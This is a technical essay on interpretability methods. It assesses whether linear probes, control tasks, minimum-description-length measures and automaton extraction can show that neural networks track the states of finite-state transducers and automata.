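The frozen probe cannot do this, because its training included no labels for any of the five machines. Only the relabelling depends on the new task's gold states, and it is a single choice among 24. The probe may have learned a few general rules, such as answering 0 at the beginning of a string, but these wouldn't help it distinguish the other three states. If it groups prefixes the way the gold transducer does, the information for that grouping has to come from the fine-tuned network.

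A frozen probe also tests whether the network still stores the states in the same way. A new probe would find the states wherever they were linearly readable, but the frozen probe finds them only if they still lie along the directions it learned before fine-tuning. The results suggest that fine-tuning mostly preserved these directions, which is good evidence that the fine-tuned network builds on what it learned from descriptions.

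Lindemann and colleagues go a little further and conclude that the network reuses the "dynamics" of state tracking, the process that takes it from one state to the next. But they probe only the encoder's top layer, where the result of any such process would appear. After fine-tuning, the lower layers could produce the same kind of vector in a different way. Probing every layer before and after fine-tuning would show whether the states emerge at the same depth, but would not identify how the network computes them. Lindemann and colleagues did not trace how the weights produce the states, and they mention a construction by Liu and colleagues (2022) only as one possibility.

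We would have learned much less if the frozen probe had failed, because fine-tuning can move the state without removing it. A network might store the state in one unit before fine-tuning and in another afterwards, with its decoder adapting so that the outputs stay the same. The frozen probe would miss the state because it gives no weight to the new unit, but a new probe would find it. If the frozen probe failed on a task and a new one succeeded, the most likely explanation would be that the representation had moved.

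### How much the choice of relabelling helps

Choosing the best of 24 relabellings after seeing the results gives the probe only a small advantage. If the probe's answers were unrelated to the gold states, the true state would not affect how often it gave each answer, so every row of the confusion matrix would be the same apart from sampling noise. Each row adds up to 100%, so the four diagonal entries would also add up to about 100% under every relabelling. In the actual test matrix, they add up to 368%.

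The argument depends on using the same relabelling for all 1,000 test strings in a task. If each string could have its own relabelling, the test would be nearly worthless for short strings, because a string that takes the machine through four different states would match any four different answers from the probe.

It would be useful to know which relabelling was best in each task. In pre-training, the start state is always numbered 0. If the network kept this convention, only the other three numbers would need matching, which leaves six possible relabellings. If the best relabelling left 0 in place in all five tasks, that would be further evidence that the network had kept its old numbering, since the strings in the new tasks don't reveal the convention.

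A relabelling is one-to-one, so it cannot merge two of the probe's states or split one of them. This keeps the comparison strict, but the probe can therefore score badly on a network that represents the task correctly in another form.

### Three explanations for a mismatch

When the probe's reading differs from the gold transducer's state, fine-tuning may have changed how the network represents the state, the network may be tracking the states of a different transducer that gives the same outputs, or it may have lost track of the state.

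If fine-tuning shifts the vectors for state 3 slightly towards those for state 1, some will cross the probe's boundary even though the decoder can still distinguish the two states. The results on the training strings fit this explanation. The probe already misses state 3 in 17.3% of cases there, although these strings average fewer than five symbols and the network was trained on them. It would be surprising if the network had lost track of the state so often here.

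The second possibility is that the network implements a different but equivalent machine. Suppose it uses two internal states where the gold transducer has only state 3, as in the version of the leading-zeros machine with two copying states. The probe might label one of them 3 and the other 1. Its predictions would disagree with the gold states at many positions even though the network made no mistake. The network could also use more than four internal states, for example by treating the first and second rounds of a cycle differently, but the probe can only output four state numbers. The confusion matrix for such a network could look much like the one for a network whose representations had moved.

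If the network has really lost track of the state, its output should normally get worse. In the five random machines, leaving aside the shorthand transitions, each transition has a 20% chance of copying its symbol and otherwise writes one of the 25 symbols or nothing, all with equal probability. Two states that both have a transition for a symbol therefore write the same thing only about 8% of the time, so a network that relied on the wrong state would usually make a mistake at the next symbol.

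The averages don't show how the mismatches are spread over the five tasks. The probe takes state 3 for state 1 in 16.9% of cases on average, which could mean a similar rate in every task, or 84.5% in one task and none in the others. Even if the confusion all came from one task, the network itself could hardly be confusing the two states. If it mistook one of its machine's four states for another most of the time, it would get most strings of around 19 symbols wrong, but an average accuracy of 94.8% over five tasks means that no single task can be below 74%. The probe would instead be failing to separate two states that the network does distinguish.

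### When the decoded states are wrong

Lindemann and colleagues also checked whether the network makes more output mistakes when the probe disagrees with the gold transducer. The network gets the output right 98.6% of the time when the decoded state sequence is entirely correct, and 89.8% of the time when the sequence contains a mistake. In a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the data at random, a difference at least this large had a probability of about 0.00005.

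The error rate is thus about seven times as high when the decoded states are wrong, at 10.2% against 1.4%. One can combine these figures with the overall accuracy of 94.8% to estimate how often the probe gets a whole sequence right. If x is the share of test strings with a correct decoded sequence, then

98.6x + 89.8(1 − x) = 94.8,

which gives x ≈ 0.57. The estimate is rough, because the 94.8% is an average over the last ten rounds of fine-tuning and the probed networks may have done slightly better or worse. At an overall accuracy of 96%, x would be 0.70. Still, it suggests that the probe decodes far fewer whole sequences correctly after fine-tuning than the 93.9% before. By the same estimate, about 85% of the network's wrong outputs fall on strings for which the decoded states are also wrong.

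This link makes it more likely that the probe measures something relevant to the network's performance, but string length could also explain it. The test strings have between 4 and 30 symbols, and both the probe and the network have more chances to make mistakes on longer strings. Their mistakes would then occur together even if they were otherwise unrelated. Differences between the tasks could have the same effect if the network and the probe both happen to do worse on the same machine. Comparing strings of equal length from the same task would remove both problems.

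One could also check whether the decoded states predict the network's mistakes. Suppose the probe decodes state 1 where the gold transducer is in state 3, and the network writes a wrong symbol there. If the gold transducer writes that same symbol in state 1, the mistake is the one the decoded state predicts. A collection of such cases would be much better evidence than the correlation, although the proper test of whether the output depends on the activations would still be to change them.

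Even when the probe decodes the state sequence incorrectly, the network writes the whole output correctly 89.8% of the time. Using a wrong state would usually spoil the output, so the decoder cannot have relied on a wrong state in most of these cases. Some of the probe's mistakes may concern the end-of-string token, where the state no longer affects what the transducer writes. For the rest, either the probe misreads a representation that the decoder reads correctly, or the decoder uses information that the probe does not measure. In the second case, the decoded state would not be what produces the output, at least on those strings.

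### Five machines from the training distribution

All five machines come from the pre-training generator, and their strings test iteration, where SIP does best. The tests with unseen combinations of transitions included at least one machine on which SIP got most strings wrong. It would be interesting to apply the frozen probe there. If the decoded states were wrong when the outputs were wrong, the network would have failed to find the right machine. If the decoded states were right but the outputs were wrong, the state representation would not be enough to explain the network's behaviour.

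The method does not extend easily to larger machines. Pre-training used machines with at most four states, so the probe has no label for a fifth. A machine with ten states would need either a new probe, which gives up the main advantage of a frozen one, or pre-training on larger machines. The same is true of the non-deterministic transducers with 21 states, whose state can also depend on later symbols. SIP succeeds on spelling, text editing and larger transducers, but there is no corresponding evidence about its internal states on those tasks.

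The second stage also lacks comparisons like those in the first. Lindemann and colleagues do not report the simple heuristic's score on the five fine-tuning tasks, where the alphabet always has 25 symbols and every machine has four states. The heuristic would probably score below its earlier 68.9% there, because that figure includes machines with only two or three states to choose from. The missing score matters less because the frozen probe receives no description of the gold transducer and so could not apply the heuristic.

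### What the tunable prefix contains

A fine-tuned network could keep its information about the new machine in the tunable prefix, in its weights, or in both. In a separate analysis, Lindemann and colleagues tuned only the prefix on the same five iteration tasks, but they did not apply the frozen probe to those networks.

The formula for the similarity between a learned prefix p and a transducer's description q, each with n vectors, is

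sim(p, q) = max_π (1/n) Σ_i cos(p_i, q_π(i)),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and π runs over all ways of pairing the vectors of p with those of q. Lindemann and colleagues approximated the best pairing, since finding it exactly is expensive. The table gives the scores for the five tasks, where the distractors are the 10,000 other machines in each comparison.

| Similarity to gold transducer | Highest similarity to a distractor |
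|---|---|
| 0.487 | 0.412 |
| 0.466 | 0.388 |
| 0.421 | 0.364 |
| 0.389 | 0.344 |
| 0.357 | 0.342 |

If the prefixes were unrelated to the descriptions, the gold transducer would rank first among 10,001 candidates about once in 10,000 tries, so even the narrow margin in the last row is unlikely to be due to chance.

Ignoring the order of the vectors makes sense only if the network also ignores it. Lindemann and colleagues tested this by shuffling each learned prefix in 20 random ways. The median drop in accuracy was 1.3 percentage points and the mean drop was 7.1 points, so most shuffles did little harm but a few did a lot. One would expect this if the network treats the prefix largely as a list of separate items, like the transitions in a description. The result is more notable because pre-training always listed the transitions in a fixed order, starting with those out of state 0.

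The comparison is more informative about symbols than about states. Of the 656 numbers that enter the vector for a transition, 512 describe its input and output symbols, and only 128 describe its two states. The matrix W can change how much each part counts, but a prefix that recorded how symbols are rewritten and nothing about states might still resemble the gold transducer more than any distractor, because random distractors differ from the gold transducer in almost all their rewritings. Distractors with the same rewritings as the gold transducer but different target states would directly test whether the prefix contains the machine's state structure.

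Two other features of the comparison probably make the similarity look lower than it is. First, the prefix may number the states differently from the gold description, and the comparison allows for reordered transitions but not for renumbered states. Second, a four-state machine with 25 symbols and no shorthand transitions has about 60 transitions on average, and Lindemann and colleagues shortened longer descriptions to fit the prefix's 50 vectors. If they cut from the end, the missing transitions would mostly be those out of state 3.

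The frozen probe would also be useful on these networks. Their weights are the same ones the probe was trained on, so changed weights could not cause a mismatch. If the probe recovered the gold states, the learned prefix would have to be playing the role of a description, directing the unchanged network through the states of a transducer that was never described to it.

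## What a probe's accuracy can and cannot show

A deterministic transducer's description and the string together determine its state. Any set of vectors from which both can be recovered therefore also determines the state, and even an untrained network may produce such vectors. A probe's accuracy is little evidence of what a network has learned without a comparison, and the right comparison depends on the transducer.

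### The state is in every layer that preserves the input

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made this objection precise. They measured how much a representation R reveals about a property T by the mutual information

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the entropy of the property, or the uncertainty about it in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains after R is known. Four equally common states have an entropy of 2 bits.

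Processing can lose information but cannot add any, so a network's vectors R contain at most as much information about T as the input S does. But if the network never gives two inputs the same vectors, one could in principle recover S from R, so R also contains at least as much. It follows that I(T; R) = I(T; S), whatever the network has learned. Pimentel and colleagues consider it a mild assumption that the vectors are distinct, because there are uncountably many possible vectors and only countably many sentences. (They ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic.)

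They had grammatical properties in mind, such as parts of speech. For transducer states the conclusion is even stronger, because the description and the string leave no uncertainty at all. H(T | S) is zero, so every layer that preserves the input contains all H(T) bits. This affects how one should understand a probe's loss. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) cites a decomposition by Zhu and Rudzicz, which in this notation is

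cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T; R) + the probe's error,

where the error measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the best possible ones given R. For states, H(T) and I(T; R) cancel, and the entire loss is the probe's error.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can find, however complex, since it gives the tightest estimate of the mutual information. For transducers, this advice would make probing pointless, because the ideal probe would recover the input string, run the transducer on it and score 100% on any network that preserves its input.

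The usual reply is that probes should measure how easy the information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept that others may mean this, and they urge researchers to define ease of extraction properly, but do not do so themselves. Their own experiments show why it matters. They compared BERT, a Transformer that represents words in context, with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context. BERT's vectors determine the word, so in theory they contain at least as much information about its part of speech as fastText's do. Yet the estimate of that information was lower for BERT in six of eleven languages, even though each estimate came from the best of 50 probes. With limited training data, the probes could not extract all the information the vectors contained.

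This kind of contrast is much clearer in the transducer experiment. An untrained Transformer given a transducer's description and a string should preserve nearly all of that input, but a linear probe on its vectors got only 42.5% of states right, compared with 99.3% after SIP's pre-training. Training cannot have added information about the state, so it must have made that information readable by a linear probe. This answers the information-theoretic objection for the pre-trained network, but it doesn't show how much computation the network had to do.

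### Reading states from symbol counts

Sometimes very little work is enough. Suppose the vector for a position in the leading-zeros task contains only n₀, n₁ and n₂, the numbers of 0s, 1s and 2s to the left. The machine is in q1 if and only if a non-zero symbol has occurred, so a linear probe can compute the score

n₁ + n₂ − ½

and answer q1 when it is positive. The probe is right at every position of every string, although the vector contains only a tally and the network has not computed a state.

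Now take a machine that reads 0s and 1s, copies every 1, and copies a 0 only if the number of 1s before it is even. It turns 01010 into 0110. It needs two states, one for an even number of 1s so far and one for an odd number. A linear probe on the counts would have to find a score

a·n₀ + b·n₁ + c

that is positive when n₁ is odd and negative when it is even. Keep n₀ fixed and let n₁ be 0, 1 and 2. The score for one 1 is exactly halfway between the scores for none and for two, so if both of those are negative, it is negative as well. No choice of a, b and c works. If n₁ took each value from 0 to 7 equally often, the best linear probe on n₁ would get five values out of eight right, or 62.5%.

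An accuracy of 99% on the leading-zeros machine may therefore show only that the network's vectors record which symbols have occurred. The same accuracy on the parity machine means that the network must have done more than count.

A probe can be accurate even if the network does not track states. For example, the network could have one unit that is active when n₁, the number of 1s, is 0, another that is active when n₁ is 1, and so on. A linear probe could then learn from its labels to answer "odd" when any of every second unit is active. The probe would be using these units as a lookup table, and it would fail on any count missing from its training data. One could check for this by training the probe on strings with up to ten 1s and testing it on strings with more.

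Networks often keep their input in an easily readable form. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trained linear probes to read the number at each position of a short sequence from an encoder's final vector. The probes were nearly perfect for simple recurrent networks and less accurate at some positions for two more elaborate designs. If the input symbols are this easy to read, a probe may also succeed on any state that depends on them in a simple way.

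### Control tasks and selectivity

Early work on probes paid little attention to such problems. According to *Probing Classifiers*, the first studies, in 2015, trained classifiers on word vectors, and by 2018 some researchers took a probe's success as a sign of how a network performs its task. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the "crisis of confidence" that followed, when researchers realised that a powerful probe might be computing the property on its own or memorising the labels.

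Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their probes labelled each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they drew a random label for each word in the vocabulary and gave it to every occurrence of that word. The labels have nothing to do with language, so a probe can only memorise them. They then defined

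selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The table gives their results in percent for the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes label parts of speech equally well, but the one with 1,000 hidden units memorises so well that its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Linear probes are safer, though even the linear probe learned most of the random labels.

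Pimentel and colleagues object to choosing probes for their selectivity. They argue that memorising is part of knowing a language, and that selective probes are those that memorise badly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot help a probe learn random labels. If a vector makes the word's identity easy to read, it helps a probe learn any labelling of words, including a random one.

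Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) built one for parts of speech using the original method, and Barez and colleagues present selectivity as the check on whether a probe's accuracy reflects the representation. However, *Probe with Participation Trophies* notes that the preference for simple probes remains disputed, and that how to interpret a result depends on the probe, its training data and the evaluation criterion as well as on the representation.

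The original control task would not work for transducers. It would assign a random state to each of at most 25 symbols. If the current symbol is linearly readable, a linear probe could learn every label and score about 100% on the control task. Selectivity would then be around zero even for a network that tracked the state perfectly. *Probing Classifiers* notes more generally that control tasks suit properties of single words and are harder to apply elsewhere.

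A better control would use the states of a decoy, another random transducer with four states and a transition for every symbol, run on the same strings. The decoy's state depends on earlier symbols much as the gold state does, but computing it would not help the network with its task. If a new probe could read the decoy's states as accurately as the gold transducer's, that accuracy would be due to the strings and the labels. The decoy should also be about as difficult as the gold transducer, because one that behaves like the parity machine would make almost any probe look selective.

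Position in the string needs its own control because every machine starts in state 0. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) has a suitable one. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to success when transplanted, and success is more common for states from early in the reasoning. The control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe can learn only how labels vary with position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The average advantage was 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. For transducers, the same control would shuffle the gold states across strings, separately at each symbol position.

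### Measuring the effort a probe needs

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how hard it is for a probe to reach its accuracy. In their setup, a sender has the vectors and their labels, and a receiver has only the vectors. They measure how many bits the sender must transmit for the receiver to learn every label. If both have a probe that gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. But the receiver does not start with the probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

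The online code includes it indirectly. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. Both sides train the same probe on these labels and use it to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until the last block. With B blocks, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels of block i + 1 | vectors of block i + 1),

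where the sum runs from i = 1 to B − 1, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks.

Suppose there are 6,400 labels for four states. With one representation, the probe gives the four states equal probability for the first 100 labels, then gives the correct state a probability of 0.9. The first 100 labels take 200 bits to encode and the other 6,300 take about 0.15 bits each, for a total of about 1,160 bits. With another representation, the probe gives the states equal probability for the first 3,200 labels before it reaches 0.9. The total is then about 6,890 bits, although the final probe is equally good.

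Voita and Titov also used a variational code, in which the sender transmits the probe's weights explicitly. Its length is

KL(β ‖ α) − E Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where α is a distribution over the weights that both sides agree on in advance, β is the distribution that training produces, and E is the average over weights θ drawn from β. The first term is the cost of the weights and the second is the cost of the labels yᵢ given the vectors xᵢ. The two codes gave similar results.

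On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents words without context, the standard probe was more accurate on the control task than on real parts of speech, at 96.3% against 93.7%. The online code was shorter for real parts of speech, at 173 kilobits against 302, which is the more sensible result. Across ten probe sizes, accuracy was higher on the control task in eight cases, while the online code was never shorter for the control task.

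The frozen probe looks good by this measure. The sender and receiver can both have it before fine-tuning begins, so for a new machine the sender needs to transmit only the state relabelling, which takes log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, and the information needed to correct the probe's mistakes. If the four gold states were equally common in the test strings, the average confusion matrix would imply that each state takes about 0.43 bits to specify given the probe's answer, compared with 2 bits without it. The receiver would also need the matrix, but that is only a few numbers. A new probe might make fewer mistakes, but the sender would have to transmit its thousands of weights, either directly or through the labels needed to train it.

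### Untrained networks and information that a task does not need

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one shows whether training made a difference, but the difference in accuracy is often small. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe identified 96.6% of parts of speech from ELMo's second layer and 96.3% from an untrained recurrent network run on ELMo's context-free word vectors. Selectivity was 31.4 for ELMo and 20.6 for the untrained network, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words. Voita and Titov found a similar pattern on ELMo's first layer. Accuracy was 97.8% with trained weights and 95.7% with random ones, but the online code was about 50% longer with random weights. In the transducer experiment, the accuracy gap between the untrained and pre-trained networks is large enough to show the difference without a finer measure.

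Even when training does make a property readable, the network's task may not require it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one network only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the decision. A probe could still read the tense of new sentences from this network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The accuracy was almost the same, 82.9%, for a network trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses.

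Much of this came from the word vectors the networks started with, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the two figures for the same type of network fell to 63.1% and 63.8%.

They also ran an experiment with artificial strings. The task was to determine whether two strings of a's and b's start with the same letter. In one version, half of the strings, chosen at random, also contained an irrelevant c. A probe could still predict from the network's vectors, well above chance, whether a string contained a c. Whether a c has occurred yet is the state of a two-state machine, just like whether a non-zero symbol has occurred yet in the leading-zeros task. So a network can represent the state of a machine that is irrelevant to its task. The effect was weaker in networks with fewer hidden units, which had less room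 for irrelevant information.

The fine-tuned SIP networks are much less likely to represent the gold states by accident. The presence of a c is easy to read from the input, but the states of an arbitrary four-state machine usually are not, and a frozen probe cannot learn them from labels. Even so, the encoder's top-layer vectors could be a by-product of a computation whose results reach the decoder in another form.

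### The controls in the transducer experiment

The table lists the checks in Lindemann and colleagues' two stages.

| Check | Probe with the description in the input | Frozen probe after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that the probe was not trained on | yes | yes |
| A probe on an untrained network | yes | no |
| A probe on ByT5 | yes | no |
| A baseline that uses the current symbol | yes | no |
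| A baseline that uses position | no | no |
| A baseline that uses the last few symbols | no | no |
| A control task or description length | no | no |
| A control dataset | no | no |
| Separate results for each type of machine | no | no |

Some of the gaps matter little. A control task would add almost nothing in the first stage, because the probe is tested on machines that were not in its training data. If each machine had its own random labels, the probe could not predict them for a new machine and would score at chance. The probe on the untrained network also roughly indicates how much position helps, since that probe could have learned to answer 0 near the start of a string. Its score was so low that position cannot explain much of the SIP probe's success, unless pre-training made position much easier to read.

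The most serious gap in the first stage is the lack of a baseline program that traces only the last few symbols. If such a program also scored about 99%, one would have to check the network's answers at the few positions where the program fails. If the network were correct at those positions, the evidence for state tracking would be much stronger than the overall accuracy suggests.

In the second stage, a control dataset in the style of Ravichander and colleagues would be useful. One could fine-tune SIP on the same input strings but make every output a copy of its input. The gold transducer's states would then have no effect on the output, and copying needs only one state if one ignores which strings the gold transducer accepts. The frozen probe should no longer find the gold states. If it still did, the network would have to be getting them from the pattern of strings in the data, since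 the gold transducer rejects many strings and its state determines which symbols can come next.

### A new probe on a fine-tuned ByT5

Lindemann and colleagues tested a probe on ByT5 only in the first stage, before any fine-tuning. A comparison with ByT5 after fine-tuning on the same five iteration tasks, where it generalised much worse than SIP, would be more informative.

The frozen probe is no use for comparing ByT5 with SIP, because nothing in ByT5's training would lead it to store states along the directions that SIP uses. One would have to train a new linear probe on each fine-tuned network, with gold states as labels. ByT5 and SIP have the same architecture, so the two probes would have the same number of weights and could use the same labels. One should train them on the short training strings and test them on the long test strings, where the two networks differ most.

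If the gold states were about as readable in ByT5 as in SIP, the frozen probe's result would still stand. But readable states could no longer explain why SIP generalises better, because a network could have them and still get most of the outputs wrong. This is quite possible, since a linear probe might recover the state of a random machine from the last few symbols, which ByT5 may well keep in readable form. Decoy machines would show how much of ByT5's probe score came from these recent symbols.

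The case for Lindemann and colleagues' explanation would be stronger if the states were much harder to read in ByT5 than in SIP. It would be stronger still if the difficulty were intermediate in models that generalised better than ByT5 but worse than SIP, such as task embeddings and SIP without its prefix. With only five machines for each model, it would be best to compare the models machine by machine. Probing ByT5 before fine-tuning would also show how much of the state a probe can read from a network that has never seen the task.

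### Results for each type of machine

A probe can have high average accuracy over random machines and still fail completely on a rare type. If one test machine in 200 behaved like the parity machine, and the probe did no better than chance between that machine's two states, overall accuracy would fall by only a quarter of a percentage point.

Machines of this type are rare in the pre-training data. The parity machine is hard because none of its symbols ever removes the uncertainty about where it started. After any string, an even start and an odd start still lead to different states. For a symbol to have this property in a random four-state machine, all four states need a transition for it, and the four transitions must lead to four different states. Leaving aside the shorthand transitions, the probability is

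0.6⁴ × 4!/4⁴ ≈ 0.012,

or about one symbol in 80. Nearly every symbol rules out some of the possible states or merges them.

A better test would therefore use machines deliberately built to cover each type. All of them can have two states, so their descriptions would be no larger than those SIP saw in pre-training, and one could apply the existing probe without retraining it. One machine could delete each 0 that comes directly after a 1, which requires it to remember only the previous symbol. The others could be the leading-zeros machine and the parity machine. Pre-training used alphabets of at least five symbols, so each machine's alphabet would need a few more symbols. The table shows how well the probe should do for each way the network might work out the state.

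| The network uses | 0 deleted after a 1 | Leading zeros | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last few symbols | right | wrong after a long run of zeros | often wrong |
| A weighted sum of symbol counts | often wrong | right | often wrong |
| The whole string, as the machine does | right | right | right |

Symbol counts can't determine the state of the machine that remembers one symbol, because 01 and 10 contain the same symbols but leave it in different states. A network could also use different methods for different machines, which would be easier to see in separate results for each machine than in an average. If it failed only on parity, the reason might be that parity machines were rare in pre-training. One could test this by adding more of them to the pre-training data and checking whether the failure disappears.

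## Recovering a state machine without telling the probe what to look for

A supervised probe can only sort a network's vectors into the states named by its training labels. Lindemann and colleagues' frozen probe always outputs one of four states, even if the fine-tuned network distinguishes six states or none. Automaton extraction instead builds a state machine from the trained network, and the experimenter compares it with the gold one afterwards.

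Most of this work concerns recurrent networks and finite automata. An automaton is like a transducer that produces no output. It reads a string and accepts the string if the last symbol leaves it in a final state.

### Clustering the vectors of a recurrent network

When a recurrent network reads the symbol x_t, it updates its vector by h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t), much as an automaton changes state, except that h_t can take infinitely many values. Around 1990, researchers began to group nearby vectors and treat each group as a state. Ginn and colleagues trace the basic procedure to Giles and colleagues (1991, 1992). Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, describe a version by Omlin and Giles (1996):

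1. Divide the range of each unit into q equal intervals, which cuts the space of vectors into cells.
2. Make the cell that contains the network's initial vector the start state.
3. From that vector, feed the network each symbol in turn, and record a transition to the cell where the new vector lands.
4. Do the same for every new cell, using the first vector that reached it, until no new cells appear.
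5. Make a state final if the network accepts at its vector, then minimise the automaton.

Suppose a network with two units, each between 0 and 1, accepts any string of 0s, 1s and 2s that contains a non-zero symbol. Let q be 2, so that each unit is either low or high. The initial vector (0.1, 0.2) is in the low-low cell, and reading a 0 gives (0.1, 0.3), in the same cell. A 1 or a 2 gives (0.9, 0.4), in the high-low cell. Any further symbol gives a vector near (0.9, 0.7), in the high-high cell, and the network stays there. The extracted automaton has three states, but the network accepts in both of the last two, so minimising merges them. The two remaining states are q0 and q1 of the leading-zeros machine, and finding them required no labelled vectors.

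But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of units. With q = 2, a network of 50 units has 2⁵⁰ cells, or about 10¹⁵. When Weiss and colleagues gave this method 1,000 seconds per network, it didn't finish, and the partial automata often had more than 60,000 states. These automata covered almost no strings of length 1,000. On the strings they did cover, they often agreed with the network more than 99% of the time, but perhaps only because nearly every vector had its own cell, which would make the automaton little more than a list of what the network did.

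Other researchers used k-means, which sorts a sample of vectors into k clusters around k centres. This avoids the explosion, but the researcher has to choose k. If k is too small, the clusters merge states that the network distinguishes, and if it is too large, they split states unnecessarily. They usually tried several values and kept the best automaton according to some rule of thumb, so the result depended partly on that rule.

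### Extraction by queries and counterexamples

Weiss and colleagues use L*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987, so they don't have to choose k. L* learns an automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether the network accepts a particular string. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton agrees with the network on every string, and returns a counterexample if it doesn't.

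Suppose a network accepts strings in which the number of 1s is a multiple of three. It accepts the empty string and rejects 1 and 11, so two states are enough at first, one for the empty string and one for 1 and 11. L* proposes an automaton that accepts only strings without 1s. The string 111 is a counterexample, so L* appends a 1 to each of the prefixes that share a state. The network rejects 1 followed by 1 but accepts 11 followed by 1, so 1 and 11 need separate states. The resulting three-state automaton is correct. L* separates states only by continuations that the network treats differently, much as the minimal transducer's definition does, so the automata it proposes are always minimal.

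Running the network answers a membership query. No finite number of runs can settle an equivalence query, so Weiss and colleagues use the hidden vectors to approximate it. They build a second automaton from a partition of the vectors, which starts as a single cell, and explore it alongside the L* automaton. If the network and the L* automaton classify a string differently during this exploration, that string is a counterexample. Two strings may also lead to the same cell but to different L* states. Some continuation then separates the two L* states, and running the network on both strings with that continuation appended shows which automaton is wrong. If it is the L* automaton, L* receives a counterexample. Otherwise, a classifier splits the cell in two.

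The search therefore refines the partition only when a string shows that this is necessary. The first split is an exception, cutting along ten dimensions at once because the search might otherwise stop at an automaton that is far too small. Every state in the final automaton is also based on strings that the network treats differently. However, the automaton is not guaranteed to match the network on all strings, and the search sometimes runs out of time.

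In 54 experiments with networks trained on randomly generated automata, the method recovered exactly the target language 36 times. In one case it stopped at a two-state automaton that fitted the network badly. It also failed on other networks, including one that had learned to recognise simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that this network also accepted 25.net, which has no @ sign. After 400 seconds the method had still not produced a faithful automaton, and a proposal with 134 states did little better than chance on the training strings. A supervised probe with labels from the correct automaton might have scored well on ordinary test strings without revealing that the network departed from that automaton.

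The states that L* finds come from the network's answers, and the hidden vectors only help to find counterexamples. Two networks that accept the same strings have the same minimal automaton, even if one updates a state and the other looks up the number of 1s in a table. Extraction by queries can therefore produce a machine that describes a network's behaviour perfectly but corresponds to nothing inside it.

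### Networks with fewer states than the automaton

In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) asked how a network's vectors relate to the minimal automaton when the match isn't exact. They generated about 500 regular languages (sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognise) with minimal automata of up to 14 states. For each language, they trained a recurrent network on 1,000 strings, half from the language and half made by swapping or shuffling characters in valid strings. They then trained classifiers to predict the automaton's state from the network's vector. Their method therefore uses labels, but they used the data to decide which labels to keep separate.

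The classifiers were not very accurate, and accuracy fell as the automata grew. Non-linear classifiers did no better than linear ones. Michalenko and colleagues suspected that the networks had merged some states. To test this, they tried merging each pair of states, kept the merge that raised the classifier's accuracy most, and repeated this until two states were left. They call the merged states superstates, and the number of merges the coarseness.

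Merging labels makes any classification task easier, so the fair comparison is with random mergers. The chosen mergers did better, and a classifier typically reached 90% accuracy after fewer of them. Michalenko and colleagues also measured whether transitions survived. Let f be the classifier, h the network's vector and a the next symbol. Their transitional accuracy is the share of positions at which

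merged state of f(next vector after h and a) = merged state of δ(f(h), a),

where δ is the automaton's transition function. This is a direct test of the updating claim, and for most automata a few mergers were enough for high transitional accuracy.

The mergers often made sense. In a language of simple email addresses, two of the first states to merge both stood for a run of letters from a to d, though in different parts of the address. In a language of dates, states at the same position in the string tended to merge.

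This is puzzling because, for any two states of a minimal automaton, some continuation leads to acceptance from one and rejection from the other. A recurrent network's only record of what it has read is its current vector, so if it had completely merged the two states, it would get some strings wrong. Such strings may have been rare in the data, or the network may have kept a small difference between the states that the classifiers missed. SIP's fine-tuned networks are unlikely to merge states completely, because their outputs are too accurate.

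### Networks with more states than the automaton

A network can also have too many states. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) observed this during training. They trained a recurrent network with 100 units on streaming parity, the task of reading 0s and 1s and reporting whether the number of 1s is even or odd. The training data was all strings of up to ten symbols, and the trained network was right on strings of up to 10,000.

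They extracted an automaton after every pass over the data. They treated each string's vector as a state, and counted two vectors as the same state if the distance between them was less than 1% of the vectors' standard deviation. The automaton had few states at first, then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every training string. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge, until every transition led back to an existing state. This made the automaton finite, and the network's error fell on strings of all lengths at once.

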